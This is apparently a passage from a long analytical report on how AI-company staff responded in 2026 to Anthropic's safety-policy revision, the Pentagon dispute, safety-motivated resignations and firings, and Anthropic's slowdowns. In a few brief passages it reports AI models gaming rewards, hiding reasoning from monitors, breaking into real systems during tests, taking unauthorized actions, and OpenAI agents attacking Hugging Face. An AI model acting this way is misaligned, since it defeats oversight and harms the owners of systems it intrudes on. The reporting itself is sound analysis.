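The point about incentives is good, but it applies to any promise that becomes burdensome when the company itself reports bad news. A natural remedy is to have outsiders make that assessment. Version 3.0 requires independent review only if a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has heavily redacted its Risk Report, although Karnofsky said the company was already arranging some reviews voluntarily.

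### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to a mast, like Odysseus. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not make their systems robust against state-backed hackers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics and to recruit people who worried about safety. He wrote that the whole point of a commitment is that others can rely on it when conditions are unfavourable.

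The reply is that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy and had a procedure for doing so. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The exception for reckless rivals was also public. In October 2026, Amodei was still defending the change as flexibility the company needed, according to thezvi.

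Some of the critics thought that Anthropic was right to drop the promise. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and said that Anthropic should never have published it. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. They point out that if Anthropic had kept the promise and then used the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* is harsher and places the change in a trend of companies weakening their commitments as profits grow.

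Anthropic followed its own rules but broke a promise to people who had relied on what its employees told them. Drake Thomas, who works there, more or less concedes this. He wrote that much of the text of the RSP's first version, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments look far more ironclad than they turned out to be, and he counted himself among those who had shown poor judgement. He also agreed that the RSP had played some role in recruitment. So some of the researchers with the best grounds for resigning had taken the job partly because of the policy.

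### What the staff did

Anthropic's staff knew about the change long before the public did. Thomas recalled that early discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely accessible inside the company in January 2025, and that drafts close to the final text were even more visible for at least three months before publication. Karnofsky described a fair amount of internal debate about whether the Roadmap would push the company as hard as the old commitments. The board approved the changes shortly before the announcement, so for most of that time objectors were arguing about a draft.

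The employees who spoke publicly afterwards mostly supported the decision. Thomas felt something like grief for the spirit of the first version but thought the new one was a substantial improvement, though he had three significant complaints and urged outsiders to find more. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher, wrote that Anthropic had misjudged how the political environment would develop, which he called sad, and that the new commitments "still have some heft". Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, had once told a critic of the first RSP that its conditions for pausing were "very clear". He now said he had meant only that Anthropic had stated where the lines were, not that they would never move.

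No group departure over the revision is documented. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, had resigned two weeks earlier, partly because of the policy change, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race*. Zarkesh, a former employee, criticised the revision later. The lack of a larger protest is weak evidence that everyone else agreed. Staff had more than a year to object privately, and outsiders can't tell how many did or whether their objections changed the drafts. Employees who thought the change a betrayal also had much to lose by saying so on social media, while praising it carried no risk.

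### Why leaving would have been a poor way to punish it

If Anthropic had trained a model past one of its thresholds without the safeguards its policy required, staff could have pointed to the sentence it had broken. Anthropic avoided such a breach by revising the policy first. The revision also gave objectors no obvious date to leave. They could have gone when discussions started, when drafts circulated, when the board voted or when the public found out. Departures scattered over 13 months would have been unlikely to start the kind of chain that Granovetter described.

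The policy change on 24 February reduced the chance of a future pause but weakened no existing safeguard, and many staff may not have thought that chance was high. Thomas had considered a unilateral pause relatively unlikely for some time, and Williams and Freund also doubted that Anthropic would have paused. Suppose the researcher with a $4 million grant from early 2025, who would have forfeited about $9 million by resigning in early 2026, put the chance of a real pause at 10% under the old policy and 5% under the new one. By resigning, they would have given up $9 million to protest against a drop of five percentage points, and would probably not have reversed it.

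It also mattered who had argued for the change. At OpenAI in 2024, safety researchers complained that executives were denying their work resources in order to favor products. At Anthropic, the main advocate of the revision had helped to invent this kind of policy and said he wanted the revision because it would reduce risk. Colleagues who thought he was badly wrong could not easily describe the dispute as one between safety and commerce. Many of them probably agreed with him. If so, the threat of resignations didn't fail here, because hardly anyone wanted to make it.

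The more lasting damage is to any threats staff might make later. Chris Painter of METR worried that a lack of fixed thresholds could lead to a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. Researchers trying to organise a walkout need such a moment. They could have asked whether a required safeguard was in place under the old policy, but version 3.0 may require them to agree first on whether Anthropic's lead is "significant", and employees who want to stay will find it easy to think that it isn't.

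Anthropic has since shown that it can hold itself back without a promise. In November 2026 it delayed training its next model, stopped the general release of new advanced models, and announced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for AI research, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. Mowshowitz had pledged to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. A six-week delay seems too short to count, though Amodei said he would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He may well be sincere, but the condition depends on what Anthropic believes, so staff who disagreed with their leaders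 about the danger could not show that anyone had broken a promise.

### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, and Claude was the first AI system on the military's classified network. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth wanted permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon threatened to cancel the contract if Anthropic did not agree, and to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally keeps for companies connected to foreign adversaries. *Anthropic rejects latest Pentagon offer* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Pentagon then proposed new wording, which Anthropic said would let officials disregard the limits "at will".

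Amodei refused on the Thursday. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he argued that in a few cases AI could undermine democratic values, and that today's systems could not do these two jobs safely and reliably. Emil Michael, the under-secretary who had been negotiating with him, called Amodei a liar with a "God-complex". Their emails came out that summer in one of Anthropic's lawsuits. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, concludes from them that Amodei had held to the same two limits throughout.

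The government carried out its threats. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon made the designation. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), a district court found in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or avoid its products.

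The RSP revision came out on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, and Landymore found the timing suspicious. But drafts had been circulating for months, and a promise about when to stop training had little to do with what the Pentagon wanted. The dispute may still have affected how staff took the revision, since anyone at Anthropic who was angry with Amodei on Tuesday had a reason to be proud of him by Thursday night.

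### How staff at three companies reacted

Anthropic employees publicly praised the refusal as soon as Amodei announced it. Trenton Bricken, who works on alignment, wrote that he had often seen the company stand by its values over three years, but that this time outsiders could see it too. Gian Segato, a data science manager, thought the refusal showed why founding Anthropic had been so important.

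More than 300 people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Stands Firm Against Demands for Its Technology by the Pentagon*. The Pentagon was negotiating with their employers too, and the signatories accused it of trying "to divide each company with fear that the other will give in" (quoted in OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*, 2026). Their reading was shrewd, because a company that refused alone would lose the work, but if all three refused, the Pentagon would have far fewer suppliers to choose from.

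Sam Altman seemed to agree with them. On the Thursday he told OpenAI's staff in a memo that he would push for the same limits, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). On Friday he defended Anthropic on television. Later that day he announced that OpenAI had made its own deal to put its models on classified systems.

At least two senior people then left OpenAI. Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research, moved to Anthropic. He praised its values but also wanted to return to doing research himself. Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw hardware for OpenAI's robotics division, said she left because of the contract. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had deserved more deliberation. When Anthropic sued the government, 37 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind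 filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

OpenAI changed its contract. Altman admitted the rush to sign had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and on the next business day he announced additions meant to make the company's principles clear. Schwarzer resigned the day after that and Kalinowski a few days later, so neither resignation can have caused the change. Fear of further departures might have contributed to it, but OpenAI was also facing public anger, and Claude had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's download rankings. The departures show that changing the wording was not enough to keep everyone.

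### Did fear of losing staff make Anthropic refuse?

Amodei is not known to have cited his staff's influence as a reason for refusing. His public case was about democratic values and the limits of the technology. The idea that staff influenced him is an inference, which the press has made fairly mildly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) observed that his stance had won his employees' support and could help the company recruit idealistic engineers. That describes a benefit of refusing, which may or may not have been a motive.

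The most direct mention of discontented staff is in a leaked memo from Amodei to more than 2,000 employees. Palantir, the contractor through which Anthropic had served government agencies, had offered a system that would supposedly block certain uses. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, Amodei complained that Palantir had assumed Anthropic's problem was "some unhappy employees" it needed to placate. He plainly thought Palantir was mistaken. But he was writing to those same employees, who would not have liked to read that he had refused the Pentagon to keep them quiet, and a chief executive who feared a walkout would have good reason not to tell anyone.

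Amodei has also said he will let people leave. When Meta offered some researchers at rival companies hundreds of millions of dollars in the summer of 2025, he told Anthropic's staff that he would not change their pay to compete. At a private investor session in early March 2026, he recalled telling them, "If you leave, you leave." By his count, Anthropic lost two people to Meta and OpenAI lost several dozen. He credited this to a team that "really believes in what we're doing". That explanation is the best reason to think staff mattered to his decision, though it is much weaker evidence than a record that he feared resignations. A leader who believes the mission keeps his researchers should expect to lose some of them if he abandons it.

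The sums involved make the inference plausible up to a point. The $200 million contract was worth less than 0.1% of the $350 billion valuation at which Anthropic's staff could sell shares that spring. If a walkout would have cost the company $20 billion, the invented figure used earlier, then raising the chance of one by a percentage point would have had the same expected cost as losing the contract. The designation was a much bigger threat, because it could frighten off customers who also worked for the Pentagon. If Amodei expected it to cost $5 billion, fear of a walkout could justify refusing on its own only if giving in would have raised the chance of one by at least 25 percentage points. It seems more likely that he meant what he said about the two limits, and that knowing his staff agreed made it easier to hold to them.

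### How plain the line was, and how united the staff were

The Pentagon dispute was easier to understand than the RSP revision. It concerned two uses of Claude, a hostile official had set a deadline, and Amodei had to answer yes or no in public. The revision replaced one long, conditional document with another, and well-informed people still disagree about what the old one promised.

The line would have been much less clear if Anthropic had accepted a compromise. OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes" with technical safeguards and said that its red lines were the same as Anthropic's. Amodei told his staff that such safeguards were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater", because a model cannot determine whether a human is supervising a weapon or whether the data it is analysing comes from Americans. If he had signed similar wording, he could have assured everyone that the limits still stood,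 and few people at Anthropic could have checked how the military used Claude on a classified network. Some would have resigned anyway, as Kalinowski did, and others would have spent weeks arguing about contract language.

In public, Anthropic's staff sided with their leaders both times, proudly over the Pentagon and with some regret over the RSP. So neither case shows what happens when most employees think their leaders are breaking their word. Their support over the Pentagon may still have limited what Amodei could do next. Employees publicly praised the company's stand on Thursday, a day before the deadline. If he had given in on Friday, he would have humiliated the people who had just vouched for Anthropic and given everyone at the company an obvious reason and date to resign together.

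Mowshowitz now has more hope for a company that takes a stand today than for one that promises to take a stand later. Employees, too, are probably more likely to support a stand the company is already taking than to enforce a promise it made earlier. They could easily back a refusal that Amodei had already announced. Enforcing a pause commitment would have required them to unite against him over test results and security gaps that most of them might never have seen.

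## Resignations from Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's staff mostly sided with their leaders in February 2026, but at least four researchers who left that year publicly linked their departures to safety. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that most such public criticism had until then been aimed at OpenAI. None of the four is known to have told Anthropic's leaders that they would leave unless the company kept a particular promise.

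### Mrinank Sharma

Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research Team, left Anthropic on 9 February. Landymore reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that he had joined the company in 2023 and had led the team since it was formed in early 2025. His work included defences that Anthropic deployed against the use of AI in bioterrorism.

In his farewell letter, which he later posted as *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" from a set of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He praised his colleagues but said that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not name a broken commitment or ask the company to change anything. He hoped to write and perhaps take a degree in poetry.

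The letter is vague partly because confidentiality agreements prevented Sharma from sharing two internal documents he had written about these pressures, one of them on strengthening Anthropic's safety mission through transparency and accountability. So he had raised his concerns internally before resigning, and his former colleagues may know much better than outsiders what he objected to. Mint linked his departure to the coming RSP revision, but the letter doesn't mention the policy.

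He didn't say in the letter what leaving would cost him. If his first grant vested over four years, he forfeited about half of it.

### Jacob Coxon

Coxon resigned on Tuesday 8 September. He was 27 and had spent three years on pre-training research, only the last four months at Anthropic. He had moved there from OpenAI because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. In a Wall Street Journal interview reported by the Greek news site Reporter.gr, he said he had found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpassed people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

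His post on X was harsher. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, accusing both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces the rest of the thread in Turkish. Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not understood how much was at stake. He thought those at Anthropic had, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to reach superintelligence first. He was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down, and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He urged other researchers to consider calling for different conditions instead of quietly carrying on with their work.

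The next day he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. But he worried about the future, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." This is consistent with his post if he thought joining the race was itself irresponsible. But that would mean Anthropic could not have kept him by honouring its existing commitments, so his departure gave its leaders little new reason to honour them.

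Anthropic's staff must serve six months before any shares vest, and Coxon left after four. He kept his equity in OpenAI. On an ordinary four-year schedule, an eighth of his Anthropic grant would have vested at six months. If the grant was worth $4 million, a hypothetical figure, he lost $500,000 by not waiting until November. He would still have forfeited the other $3.5 million if he had left then.

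Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press for its report *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). Four days later, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to pace itself. Anthropic's researchers were the quickest to answer Coxon.

### Joe Benton and Shaya Zarkesh

Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, which evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. He had planned to explain his decision eventually, and Coxon's resignation prompted him to do it that week. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He said this was "not about one particular company", and thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

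Zarkesh also left around the end of August. He had joined in October 2024 to train models to operate computers, and rose to lead a team that built internal research infrastructure. He published his reasons in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) on 26 November and updated the letter on 1 December. He wrote that he left partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off.

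In his explanation, staff who believe Anthropic will do more good than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and so to give up safety measures that would slow it down. They also have a reason to think badly of their rivals, because Anthropic's speed is harder to defend if OpenAI can be trusted. Zarkesh was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind.

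Zarkesh came closest to naming a broken commitment. He gave two examples of Anthropic giving up safety policies because of competition: it removed its pause commitment, and it reversed a decision to end zero data retention. Under zero data retention, an AI company does not store business customers' exchanges with its models, which makes misuse harder to detect. He also gave the company "a great deal of credit" for delaying its next training run, letting in outside evaluators and moving capabilities researchers to safety work.

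He had stayed for about six months after the company withdrew the pause commitment, and his letter appeared three months after he left. It appealed to his former colleagues to question their distrust of other companies, but made no threat. Anthropic's leaders had little reason to see his departure as a penalty for the February revision, even if the revision contributed to it.

Benton, Zarkesh and Coxon left within about two weeks of each other. A joint statement from a safety researcher, an infrastructure lead and a pre-training researcher would have been hard to dismiss as one person's unhappiness. Instead, the public heard from two of them in September and from the third after Anthropic's shares had started trading. Staff who might have followed three people saw, at most, one famous resignation and one fairly quiet one.

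### Why Coxon reached so many people

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by Thursday 10 September, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with the 6.1 million views that Jan Leike, a far more senior figure, drew when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024, and the about 1 million that Sharma drew in two days. It also points out that Coxon's argument was hardly new.

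The clearest difference was that people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon almost at once. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within a decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the rest of his reply, where he said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks said he was speaking for himself and not for the company.

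When Leike criticised OpenAI, Altman and Brockman defended it, so a reader could see the dispute as one between a disappointed employee and his bosses. Coxon's case is hard to explain that way after Hubinger's reply.

Coxon's forfeited shares also helped, but only later. He had not mentioned them in the thread, and the post had already passed 115 million views when Axios reported that he had left before any of them vested, so they can't have started its spread. The forfeiture did counter the suspicion that he was promoting his own investment, and it gave news organisations another story about him.

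Timing probably mattered at least as much. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, which gave people a concrete example of AI escaping control. Lichtenberg adds that Americans had turned against data centres since the spring. In one recent survey, 64% said building them rapidly was not a good thing. Politicians also responded quickly. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

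Some of this attention may have been due to chance. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. True and false claims can both spread this way, so 150 million views don't make Coxon's warning better founded than Sharma's. A researcher planning to resign in protest should not expect similar attention, and Anthropic's leaders have no reason to expect every resignation to attract it.

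### What giving up the shares shows

"I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon told Axios. People suspect AI companies of issuing warnings to raise their valuations, because a product that could end the world also sounds very valuable. Landymore raised a related suspicion about Sharma's letter, that resignations of this kind often advertise the person leaving or their next start-up. Coxon, however, said he was leaving the industry.

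Giving up money makes a warning more believable because an insincere person would be less willing to do it. As an invented example, suppose an outsider thinks a departing researcher is equally likely to be sincerely afraid or looking for attention. Suppose also that one in five sincere people would leave two months before their shares vest, but only one in 50 attention-seekers would. If the researcher leaves that early, the outsider should think they are ten times as likely to be sincere as to be looking for attention, which is a probability of about 91%.

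How much this proves depends on what else the person owns. Coxon had worked at OpenAI for well over two years, and his shares in it may already have made him financially comfortable. Daniel Kokotajlo gave stronger evidence of sincerity in 2024, when he risked about 85% of his family's net worth by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. The possible interest in harming Anthropic that Coxon's OpenAI shares gave him is not a serious reason to doubt him, because he criticised OpenAI at least as severely.

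An employee who leaves with nothing may give up less money than one who keeps part of a grant. Suppose Zarkesh's first grant was worth $1 million in early 2025 and vested over four years. When he left, about 54% would have been unvested, and those shares would have been worth about $8 million at the listing price. Coxon's hypothetical $4 million grant was four times as large, but it would have been worth less than $6 million at the listing if he received it in early summer. "He left with nothing" is easier to report than the loss of part of a grant, but usually only newcomers leave with nothing, and they have had the least time to see how the company behaves.

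Even if Coxon was sincere, he could be wrong. Forlini complained that he offered no documents, named no leader who should resign and identified no project to shut down. She quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said that Coxon was describing broad ideas rather than any company's wrongdoing. They are right that regulators could do little with his post. But Coxon said he saw no compromise on safety, so he would have had no evidence of one to publish, and he did suggest agreements between companies and a possible temporary ban. Forlini also saw an advantage in his lack of detail, because other researchers might find it easier to speak if nobody expected them to prove misconduct.

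One critic, the investor Azeem Azhar, wrote that if Anthropic was intellectually honest, the risk would appear in its listing documents, SiliconANGLE reported. Anthropic published its filing seven weeks later and included human extinction among the risk factors. This is only modest evidence of sincerity, since lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of.

### Should the others leave too?

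A month after Coxon resigned, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, published an open letter to researchers under the heading "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". On 31 October the blogger Scott Alexander attacked that general view in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026). SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", his name for the belief that careful companies must stop on their own and careful employees must quit, whatever happens to the AI race afterwards.

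Alexander would prefer a global pause, but he wants a plan in case governments don't agree to one. In that plan, the most careful companies race until shortly before superintelligence and then stop for as long as their lead over the next company lasts. If they are six months ahead, they can spend six months studying the most advanced models and learning how to make them safe. That time would be of little use without good alignment researchers, and the companies would have none if all those researchers had followed Bengio's advice.

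The weak point in this plan is that the leaders have to stop when they have the most to lose by stopping, and a researcher who stays for Alexander's reason is betting that they will. In February, Anthropic withdrew its written promise to pause, and Zarkesh's account of how it makes decisions is not encouraging. Its recent training delay is some evidence that the leaders would stop.

Many people stay because they expect someone less careful to take their job. Coxon described the same reasoning applied to the company as a whole. In *The Singularity Paradox*, Alberto ridicules the result, which is that founders started OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in turn, each to stop an earlier company from winning. The argument is weaker if good researchers are hard to replace, and Alexander called them "nearly irreplaceable" in November, in *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

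The effect of that scarcity depends on the job. If Anthropic struggles to replace a pre-training researcher like Coxon, it will develop more powerful models more slowly, but if it struggles to replace someone like Sharma, it may release the same models with weaker protections. The case for leaving is therefore much stronger for people who make models more capable than for those who make them safer. Even when capabilities researchers leave, slowing Anthropic helps only if the companies that overtake it are not significantly worse.

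People who leave lose their say in decisions and can no longer see what the company does, and in this industry their knowledge is out of date within months. But staff can share little of what they know while they stay, and Sharma's case shows that confidentiality agreements can still bind them after they leave. Benton may have avoided part of this problem by going to METR. METR had access to OpenAI's internal records that summer, so its staff may still see inside a frontier company, with more freedom to criticise it.

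Staff probably overestimate their influence. Douglas (2026) argues in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* that the whole field of AI safety leans too far towards working with the companies. Young researchers want mentors at frontier companies, some treat safety fellowships as a route to jobs there, and people worry about antagonising Anthropic. If, as Marks remarked, the most senior people at AI companies are already the most worried, one more worried employee is unlikely to change the company's direction. That employee could still do useful work on a particular safeguard, which seems a better reason to stay than general influence.

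Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* says that companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire people. A resignation can have this effect even if it changes no policy at the time. Wiblin wants staff to object loudly, and sometimes to quit and speak publicly. But each person can resign from a company only once, and most resignations get far less attention than Coxon's.

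Coxon's warning was also much more convincing because people who had not resigned agreed with it. If Hubinger and Marks had left in the spring, their agreement in September would have come from former employees, as Benton's did. The public probably learned more from one departure, with current employees confirming the warning, than it would have from three departures. That doesn't mean everyone else should stay, but those who do have reason to speak openly when a colleague leaves.

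**Complicity.** Some people think it is wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, whatever would happen if they refused. The computer scientist Cal Newport was appalled that Hubinger and Marks could describe the danger and keep working. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves, but thinks they can do great harm without it. He wants companies to stop racing to strengthen agents that have hacking tools and run unsupervised for long periods.

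Bengio wrote from experience, having for years played down the arguments of colleagues who thought AI unsafe, because he couldn't face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. Zarkesh similarly said that he hadn't realized how much of his own reasoning was motivated until he left. Anyone who believes they have good reasons to stay in a well-paid job they enjoy should worry that they are making the same mistake.

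A safety researcher can reply that they are trying to reduce the danger, and that resigning might ease their conscience but leave everyone else with a less safe model. This is a good answer if their work makes a model safer than it would otherwise have been, but a weaker one if the work mainly allows the company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. The researcher may not know which is true, and the company has an interest in telling them that their work makes the model safer.

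Neither Bengio's advice nor Alexander's suits everyone at Anthropic. A pre-training researcher who shares Coxon's beliefs has a strong case for leaving now, while a safety researcher with a specific and useful job has a reasonable case for staying, though that can change. A safety researcher who stays because they expect Anthropic to stop before building superintelligence could write down today what would convince them that it won't, and give a copy to a colleague who will hold them to it.

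## Staff who organised without leaving, July to December 2026

Only a few researchers publicly tied their departures from Anthropic to safety in 2026, but more than 1,300 people at AI companies signed a letter about slowing AI development. By November some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted their companies to stop training the most powerful models. Anthropic slowed parts of its work several times that year. Its staff may be partly responsible, though most of the evidence points to other causes.

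### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research, in which AI systems help to build their successors. They wanted to make a slowdown possible if one ever became necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

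akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories that day. It had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 on 2 August. The signatories worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies such as Thinking Machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

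They asked the government because no company wanted to slow down alone and fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem.

The signatories demanded nothing from their employers and did not threaten to resign, so the companies could easily agree with them. The letter cannot have put much pressure on Amodei, who signed it himself. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's endorsement, in which the company accepted that AI might one day advance so fast that the world would need to slow it. Anthropic later said it wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible.

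Even so, almost a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names. Some may simply have wanted privacy, or may not have known that their leaders would sign. But if people hesitate to sign their names to a request their chief executive supports, far fewer will do so for one he opposes. The letter was more useful for showing researchers how many people at rival companies shared their concern, which they would need to know before attempting a joint protest.

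### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

OpenAI had been looking for the source of a September article about its Astra model, which reportedly uses a design that improves performance but makes the model's reasoning harder for people to see. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, summarising the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI suspected the three researchers it fired of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI's security team asked them to unlock their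 personal phones and show their messages on Signal, an encrypted app. The researchers denied being the source of an article in The Information about the model, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026).

Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him only one reason for firing him, the way he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve that ability. He says he removed sensitive details from anything he shared, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety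 researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. The company replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. OpenAI said that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It also said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was completing contracts with outside safety assessors.

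Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the accusations of leaking "now seem to be false", but didn't explain how he knew. Both sides seem to agree that the dispute was about contact with people outside the company. Researchers who want to organise across companies need that kind of contact, so the dismissals probably discourage them whichever account is true.

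### Calls to stop training

On 24 November Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about their companies' unreleased models. It had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, staff were debating whether to restrict future models to internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Some believed researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted training to stop.

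Their main technical worries were that models trained with rewards can find ways to get the reward without doing the task properly, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. Several staff also questioned how seriously management took safety, according to Mint.

An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

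The Axios report is good evidence of disagreement but doesn't show how widespread it was. Its two dozen sources include people who opposed a halt, and Anthropic alone had more than 2,000 employees that spring. Politicians noticed quickly, and Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. But anonymous sources cannot bargain with a chief executive, and these are not known to have set a deadline or said what they would do if training continued.

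### What Anthropic slowed, and when

Most details of events before September come from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| February | Undid three days of training on its Mythos Preview model | The model was learning to game its rewards |
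| April | Froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month | Faulty tasks were appearing faster than staff could fix them |
| April to early summer | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features | Its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences |
| From 23 July | Halted outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Claude had broken into real systems during tests |
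| By 31 August | Paused riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | It needed time to add monitoring |
| 12 September | Promised to admit embedded evaluators, in Amodei's first essay | AI was speeding up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| 30 November | Delayed its next model by at least six weeks, set a 14-day wait before new models help build successors, and moved more than 100 more staff to safety work, in Amodei's second essay | It wanted to meet a higher standard of safety |

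The first five steps came before Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes the transfer of 150 engineers together with the summer pauses, but Anthropic says that effort began in early April, before the letter and the July disclosures. By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed its cybersecurity tests and most of its reinforcement learning.

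The steps also differ in how much they slowed Anthropic down. Embedded evaluators are outsiders with access like an employee's, who check whether a company follows its own safety practices. Admitting them does not in itself delay a model. The 14-day wait does, but it exempts safety, security and alignment work once a model is cleared for internal use. The shortest wait that Amodei wants the law to require is 60 days (Mathur).

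### Why Anthropic slowed down

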